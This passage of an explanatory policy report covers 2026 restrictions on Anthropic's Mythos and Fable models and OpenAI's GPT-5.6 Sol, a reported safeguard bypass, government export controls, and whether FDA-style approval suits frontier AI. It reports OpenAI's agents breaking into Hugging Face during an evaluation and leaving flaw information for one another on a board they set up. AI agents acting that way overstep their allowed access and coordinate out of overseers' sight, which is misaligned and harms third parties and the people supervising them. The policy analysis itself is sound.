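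Anthropic later tested whether the bypass had exposed abilities that other models lacked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also saw no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis.

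The government still had some reason for concern. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a bypass matters more than it would in a weaker model, and a later one might expose more of those abilities. Officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable without waiting for the review process in the new order, according to Developments Today's *Government Pressure Meets the Limits of Model Security*. That accusation is weaker than it sounds, because the process did not yet fully exist and Anthropic says government testers had examined the safeguards before launch.

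The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

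Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about bypasses and computing power for research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made these commitments. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim had been to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not name a technical standard that the model had failed and then met.

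Anthropic proposed a scoring system for future disputes, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two.

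### The restriction of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable was offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), there were about 20 partners, all approved by the administration. OpenAI did not name them.

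OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users, businesses and the defenders who needed them. The company nevertheless accepted the delay as the quickest way to a wide release. Its own tests gave some support to its view that the model could be released. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not develop a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks. It acknowledged that tests cannot cover every way of using a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

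CAISI did further testing, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying companies alone decide when to release their models and that "no such permission is required or granted". The official's account matches the order's legal terms, but OpenAI had changed its plans because the government asked, two weeks after it had effectively taken a competitor's product off the market.

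The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the result is a licensing system in disguise. It complains that nobody outside the talks knows what made these models too dangerous or what made them safe enough. The published record partly supports this complaint, which bears on whether AI needs something like the FDA. Anthropic described in detail the fix that preceded Fable's return. For Sol, the public learned that more testing took place but little about what the testers concluded.

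### Wider access by December

Anthropic continued to release a public model alongside a restricted one. It made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the website mythos.one, and gave only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5.1. It split access the same way for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November. When Fable's safeguards detect a risky request, Fable may decline it or pass it to another Claude model.

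The restricted model's purpose has also widened. Mythos Preview went to organisations for defending software, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, with a verification programme for each. Security teams can apply for fewer limits on some of the company's general models. Alongside the 5.2 models, Anthropic published a system card, its report on a model's tests and safety.

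Anthropic's results suggest that its restricted and public models now differ mostly in their safeguards. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, a general model, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 has since scored 89.6%, but the public Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model. Anthropic withheld a model in April to protect the public, but as of December it relies on classifiers and training to keep most users from abilities that its public models already have, so a failure in those safeguards would matter more.

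By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Some security companies would rather Anthropic kept nothing, since their prompts can reveal weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic is preparing a version that runs automated monitoring on data the customer holds, and until it is ready, some existing members can keep their no-retention terms for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI warned in April that no-retention arrangements, and access through other companies' platforms, could leave it knowing less about who was using a model and why.

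### Whether the limits held

The expansions described so far were planned. Anthropic went from limiting access to about 50 organisations to releasing a public model in nine weeks, and OpenAI made abilities available to lower access tiers as it refined its checks. Neither company hid this or broke a promise, so it was not function creep. However, the public evidence was uneven, and nearly all of it came from the companies that stood to gain from wider sales.

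Leakage is access by people outside the vetted group. At least a few unauthorised parties got into Mythos within about five weeks of its announcement, according to a report carried by The Verge Today. This matters because the restricted group was then at its smallest, and Anthropic had chosen its members for their importance to security. Access by a few intruders is still very different from a public release, and there is no public evidence that they used the model in an attack.

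Many of the later rules address this risk. A physical security key makes a stolen password useless, and OpenAI's requirement that GPT-6 Cyber customers connect from approved internet addresses makes an account harder to share. Neither stops an approved employee from running requests for somebody else. The companies rely on monitoring to detect that, and they do not appear to have published how many vetted users they have caught or expelled.

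The clearest official evidence on resale came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The finding shows that a market exists where access to the vetted tiers could be resold, but not that it has been, because resellers can also trade in ordinary paid accounts.

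Vetting users also doesn't control what a model does on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI was running itself. Two employees said at a conference that the agents had left information about flaws for one another on a message board they created, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but when OpenAI launched it the following month, the company listed both misuse and misalignment as risks of reducing safeguards. It advised customers to isolate the model from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to have its actions reviewed.

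Even a restriction that nobody gets around can lose its value if someone else releases an equally capable model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On 26 June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws and used about a third as much output. Sol came with safeguards, and OpenAI limited its release. An open-weight model of the same ability would be harder to contain, because nobody can withdraw it or add a classifier once people have copied it.

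The British agency said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Most of these attackers apparently did not need a model like Mythos, so the agency's finding does not show that open models have reached that level.

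## What the cases share, and whether drug-style approval suits frontier AI

A regulator or a court formally permitted the technology in four of the eight cases: smartwatches, Oxevision, driver cameras and Delhi's facial recognition. The other four spread without that kind of permission.

| Case | What officials reviewed | Purpose named | Later use | Did approval help bring it about? | What limited it |
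|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartwatches and fitness bands | Apple's heart apps, but not Whoop's blood pressure estimate | Heart readings for information only | Blood pressure estimates sold as wellness; activity data in insurance, workplaces and courts | Little; insurers and employers were already using step counts | FDA rules on makers' claims; employment and privacy law |
| Oxevision | Pulse and breathing readings | Occasional checks alongside ordinary rounds | Movement alerts and live video on wards; police cells | Probably in hospitals; not in police cells, where trials came early | Consent rules at some hospitals; little in police cells |
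| NarxCare | Nothing | Helping clinicians read prescription records | Refusal of painkillers; police had used the records long before doctors did | No approval; state laws on checking records created demand | Warrant laws in some states, which federal subpoenas override |
| Driver cameras | In the US, where the camera sits on the windscreen | Road safety, including correcting risky driving | Pay, bonuses and discipline | Partly; it removed an obstacle for heavy vehicles | Consent law in Illinois; a union contract at UPS; data rules for built-in EU systems |
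| Voice and emotion analysis | Nothing; Kintsugi closed before an FDA decision | Helping clinicians screen for depression | Free release to anyone; a fake-voice detector advertised as "FDA-grade" | No approval, though Kintsugi advertised its attempt | EU ban on inferring emotions at work |
| Delhi's facial recognition | A two-week trial, allowed by the High Court | Finding missing children | Rallies, riot suspects and protests | Yes, as a justification, though police would probably have bought it anyway | No statute; a Supreme Court challenge |
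| TraceTogether | Nothing; ministers made a promise | Contact tracing only | A murder investigation | No; the police already had the power | A 2021 law; deletion of the data |
| Restricted AI models | Companies vetted users; government testers examined some models | Mainly defending software | Public release with safeguards; life sciences | The companies planned to widen access from the start | Safeguards, identity checks and government pressure |

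### How far approval explains the later uses

Approval contributed less to the later uses than one might expect. It helped most clearly in Delhi, where the police could cite a judge's order when asked where the system came from. The American windscreen exemptions also helped, but only by letting companies mount the cameras.

Official backing short of formal approval mattered at least as much. State laws required doctors to check prescription records, and NarxCare's scores appeared alongside those records. Singapore's ministers promised that TraceTogether would be used only for contact tracing, and people signed up partly because of that promise. Neither the laws nor the promise required anyone to test the technology first. Fitness bands are an exception, since insurers and employers bought them with little or no official encouragement.

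The part of the technology that spread was usually one that nobody had reviewed. The FDA reviewed Oxevision's pulse readings but not the movement alerts, which run all day on the wards. American regulators considered where a driver camera should sit but did not address the footage. Delhi is the exception, because the police used the same software on protesters that the court had let them try on lost children.

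In four of the cases, mainly the data moved to a new use. Fitbit records went to prosecutors, prescription records to police, driving clips to managers and contact logs to detectives. Better testing of the device would not have discouraged these uses and might have encouraged them. The Fitbit was useful to prosecutors in the Dabate murder trial because the court accepted it as reliable. Delhi's police, Kintsugi and the AI companies moved the product itself to new targets or new users. There is less evidence that a product's reputation carried over to its new use, only Kintsugi's "FDA-grade" advertisement and a hospital leaflet that introduced Oxevision as a medical device. Nobody has shown that either persuaded anyone.

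The organisation that wanted the wider use could usually authorise it too. Delhi's police wrote their own order, Amazon set its own scoring rules, and Anthropic chose when to release Fable 5. Singapore was an exception because its parliament took the decision away from the police. Whoop was also an exception, in a way, because it needed the FDA to change its position.

The people with the least say were generally those the system watched or scored. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a New York research group often critical of the technology industry, distinguishes an AI system's users, who buy it, from its subjects, the people they use it on. A driver or a patient in seclusion is a subject. Someone who buys a smartwatch is both, but may become mainly a subject if an employer or insurer asks for the readings.

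The limits also differed in whether they applied to the product or to its use. EU legislators built the limit into the driver warning systems they require, so an employer has no recording to ask for. A limit on use depends on someone noticing a breach and acting on it. Bamboo Health, for instance, tells police not to use its overdose score, but states decide who sees the data. Singapore's law, which is backed by prison terms, also limits use, and it appears to have held.

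Design limits have drawbacks, as the EU rule does for coaching, and some are weaker than they look. Amazon's researchers, for example, got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

### The idea of an FDA for AI

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the old question of whether a government agency should decide when models like it are ready for release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that the aim was to protect business and government networks.

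The order President Trump signed in June was voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "There will not be an FDA for AI". He said an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress. Three days earlier, the government had lifted the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market, so officials rejected formal licensing just after using a blunter power with much the same effect.

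### The case for it

The argument for approval starts with the history of drug regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts that in 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid version of a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required them to show in trials that their drugs worked.

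AI Now Institute thinks drug regulation offers three things that AI regulation lacks, though it calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and does not say whether the United States needs a new agency. One of the three is evidence. Companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they had to show it to a regulator, and AI developers are in a similar position now. The institute wants evidence of benefit as well as harm, because a regulator cannot weigh the two if it has only looked for harm. The cases support the call for evidence of benefit. Reviewers found little proof that ward surveillance did what hospitals bought it for, and nobody has tested whether using NarxCare's score reduces overdoses.

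Another is the power to refuse approval. A company has the most reason to cooperate before it can sell its product. Once the product is on the market, a large firm may treat a fine as a routine expense.

The last part of the package, monitoring after sale, is the weakest. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply once a product is in use. Kim is harsher about the monitoring of medical devices, describing a series of schemes that suffered from missing and inaccurate reports. The FDA warns that its main database of device problems cannot be used to work out how often they happen. Anyone who wants lighter review before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards needs to explain why monitoring would work better for AI.

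*Certified Safe* describes a possible approval process, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release and the company would plan an experiment to show that it met each one. A model that passed would get a "deployment card" setting out where and how the company could release it, along with continuing safety duties.

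There are few frontier models, so reviewing each one individually would be feasible. The experiments are the difficult part. Writing a complete list of requirements and designing tests that reliably show a model meets them are both open problems, according to the proposal. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which researchers have refined over decades, but AI testers have no method as well established.

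### The case against it

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, argues that AI models differ in kind from drugs. Testers can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and nobody can estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has thought of. If developers cannot eliminate their own models' errors, he says, a government certificate would mostly give people false comfort.

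Kim seems to say the opposite, that medical AI resembles a drug more than a catheter, and suggests, among other things, moving it to the part of the FDA that reviews drugs. Both Kim and Lyons can be right because they are writing about different products. Kim is writing about software with a single job, such as flagging possible strokes, which a trial on patients can test. Lyons is writing about general-purpose models, which have no specific use for a trial to test.

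Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, reached a similar view with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments, and see four areas in which it fits frontier AI poorly. The regulated product is hard to define, since a company can keep altering a model and others can build on it. The harms are deeply uncertain as well as hard to measure. Risks can spread from one system or user to others, whereas most drugs affect only the person who takes them. And many actors develop and deploy a model, so no single applicant controls the result. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

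The AI Now Institute mostly agrees. It thinks FDA-style review works best for a particular application, and that a general model may present "potentially intractable challenges" because a regulator would have to identify every possible harm in advance. For general models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system, with clear documentation of the model as a minimum.

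Lyons also argues that approval costs protect large companies from smaller ones. That concern is fair for medical AI, where the cost of regulatory work helped put Kintsugi out of business, but weaker for frontier models, which already cost more than $100 million each to train in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. A rule limited to those models would affect few small firms, although a long delay could cost much more than the paperwork.

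He would prefer to let companies police themselves, with lawsuits as a backstop, and he gives Anthropic's handling of Mythos as the example to follow. Events since May make this less persuasive. Unauthorised people got into Mythos within about five weeks, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during OpenAI's own test. Lawsuits can compensate people, but they come too late to prevent the kind of harm that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

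The Cato Institute objects on political grounds. It expects any agency that can block models to end up favouring the companies it regulates or punishing ones the government dislikes. It says the danger is greater with AI because models produce speech. Yet it considers the informal arrangement of 2026 worse in some ways than an FDA. The FDA follows an established process, must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and answers to Congress. Anthropic got the controls on Fable lifted through private negotiation, after a complaint from another company. Cato wants Congress to pass a narrow law that requires published reasons for decisions and provides a way to challenge them.

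That seems right about Fable. In June the alternative to approval was an order that arrived three days after launch and was based on an unpublished standard. This weakens the simplest objection to approval, that the alternative is a free market.

### Voluntary testing and the bills in Congress

The day before Hassett spoke, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, proposed a voluntary scheme in *Kicking the Tires* (2026). Companies could give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, two or three weeks with a model before general release. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could order companies to submit models for review. The most likely legal basis, the Defense Production Act, lets the president direct private industry towards defence needs, but they thought it would not authorise compelled testing.

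The more original part is what happens if CAISI finds that a model would expose important systems to attack. CAISI would tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. If CISA's director then judged that a serious incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and others check and repair their systems. Drug approval has no equivalent, because the FDA decides whether a product can be sold but does not pay to prepare the people it might harm.

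Ball and Frazier thought companies would agree to testing because none would want the blame for an attack after skipping it. They were largely right, as OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol when the government asked. But they omitted export controls from their list of powers the president might try to use, and the government used those controls against Anthropic five weeks later. Companies may therefore be cooperating out of fear as much as prudence. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the June scheme mandatory in practice for that reason.

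They also hoped that a voluntary scheme would keep a compulsory one from being considered, but it has not quite done so. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The law would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed over who would run the tests.

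A power to block differs from a requirement for approval. Today a new drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell its drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. The Senate draft sounds closer to the 1938 system, which puts the burden on the government to find a problem in time, so the government would need testers good enough to do that.

Other proposals do not include a veto. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require independent audits, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that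 Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. A week later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### Whether approval would have caught the later uses

Drug-style approval would have required evidence before anyone adopted the technologies in the table, and a regulator could have refused them. Delhi's facial recognition would almost certainly have failed, because it did so badly at finding missing children. The judges complained, but they were hearing a case about a lost child, not licensing a product, and the police kept the software.

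NarxCare would probably have struggled to win approval too. A reviewer would have asked how many patients flagged in an ordinary clinic go on to overdose, and the answer would have been very few. An approval requirement could have kept the scores off doctors' screens, but police would still have had access to the prescription records.

In other cases, drug-style approval would have changed little. TraceTogether worked roughly as intended, and the problem lay in a criminal procedure code that a health regulator would have had no particular reason to read. Given the evidence on coaching, a safety regulator might well have approved driver cameras, and Amazon would then have scored its drivers with an approved product. Oxevision did go through review, but under a law that excluded the tracking functions from FDA oversight. Kintsugi is the oddest example, because the demand for evidence kept its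 unproven software out of the medical market and the company then made it available to everyone.

Approval is fairly good at stopping products that do not work. But many of the later uses did work, in that the employer or the police got what they wanted, and the objection was to how the people the technology was used on were treated.

Drug approval does not prevent later uses either. Kim cites Adderall, a stimulant approved for attention deficit disorder. It also suppresses appetite, and one American doctor prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss. The law leaves such decisions to doctors. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug the FDA has approved. Nobody plays that role for chatbot users. The staff who vet applicants for OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted models come closest, but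 they work for the companies selling those models.

For frontier models, the timing of approval would also matter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which a check at the point of sale would not have covered. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission before training, partly to address risks inside the company, but acknowledges that secret internal use would be hard to prevent.

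### Lessons that carry over

Limits on use carry over to AI best when they apply to a particular use rather than to the model. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work applies whichever model an employer uses. Approval can also cover a narrow product built on a general model. For example, the FDA cleared UpDoc for adjusting insulin doses without having to decide whether its language model was safe for everything else. For the general model, a regulator could more easily forbid a few dangerous uses than list the permitted ones, though somebody would still have to detect violations, which a company can at least look for if it runs the model on its own computers.

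Drug-style review before each expansion of access also suits frontier AI when developers release a model to a restricted group first. Drug companies test a new drug on a small group and then on larger ones, and regulators can stop them between stages. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200, and then to the public, largely on its own judgement. An outside reviewer could have asked at each step how many vetted users had misused the model and what had leaked.

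The review should probably cover changes to the model as well as to its audience. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers retrained a language model several times, changing only the random starting values of its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. A regulator therefore could not safely approve an update just because the developer called it minor.

The main difficulty is speed. The 1962 drug law gave the FDA 180 days to reject an application. If Anthropic had applied to release Fable 5 on the day it launched, 9 June, a 180-day review would have lasted until 6 December, after the company had released two successors. A review of each expansion would have to take weeks, as Ball and Frazier proposed, and a quick review will miss more.

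Deletion rules only partly suit frontier AI. Deleting the data worked in Singapore and works by design in European vehicles, but AI companies need records of what people ask their models in order to catch misuse. Anthropic's 30-day limit on Mythos data leaves time to investigate while reducing the harm from a leak. Without a ban like the EU's on reusing the data for other purposes, a company could still put those records to a new use within the 30 days. Regulators can also order a company to delete the model itself, which is practical when that company holds the only copies. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, destroy face recognition software it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent.

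Expiry dates are easy to set, but the cases suggest that approval should lapse by default unless it is renewed. The Delhi court set a two-week trial, but nothing was switched off when it ended. The two-year terms of the early American camera exemptions gave opponents a regular chance to object, until the exemptions became permanent. An expiry date on access to an AI model would be simple to enforce if the developer hosts the model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for the whole world in June, so it could do the same for one group of customers whose approval had run out. The harder problem is political, because businesses that depend on a model will press for renewal, as would the defenders it helps.

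### What a model's lack of a single purpose changes

Medical reviewers test a product against its intended use, and a general-purpose model does not have one. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose systems are much less likely to make claims that anyone could test. A regulator could still test whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers, as government testers already do. Passing those tests would be very little evidence that the model gives good advice on blood pressure tablets. If the public took a licence based on them as a judgement on the model's medical advice, approval would produce the false comfort that Lyons fears.

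The other difference is that drugs can be recalled. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find Massengill's poisonous medicine, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. The developer of an open-weight model has no way to recover the copies people have downloaded, so they could keep using them after the model's approval expired or a court banned it.

Prior review is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because it is the only stage at which a regulator can block an open-weight model. A developer can correct a mistake with a hosted model within hours, with some disruption to customers. That would favour a strict check before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, and a lighter check with closer monitoring for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The drawbacks are that outside researchers can examine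 open models more freely than hosted ones, and that a US law would not bind a foreign developer who published an equally capable model from abroad.
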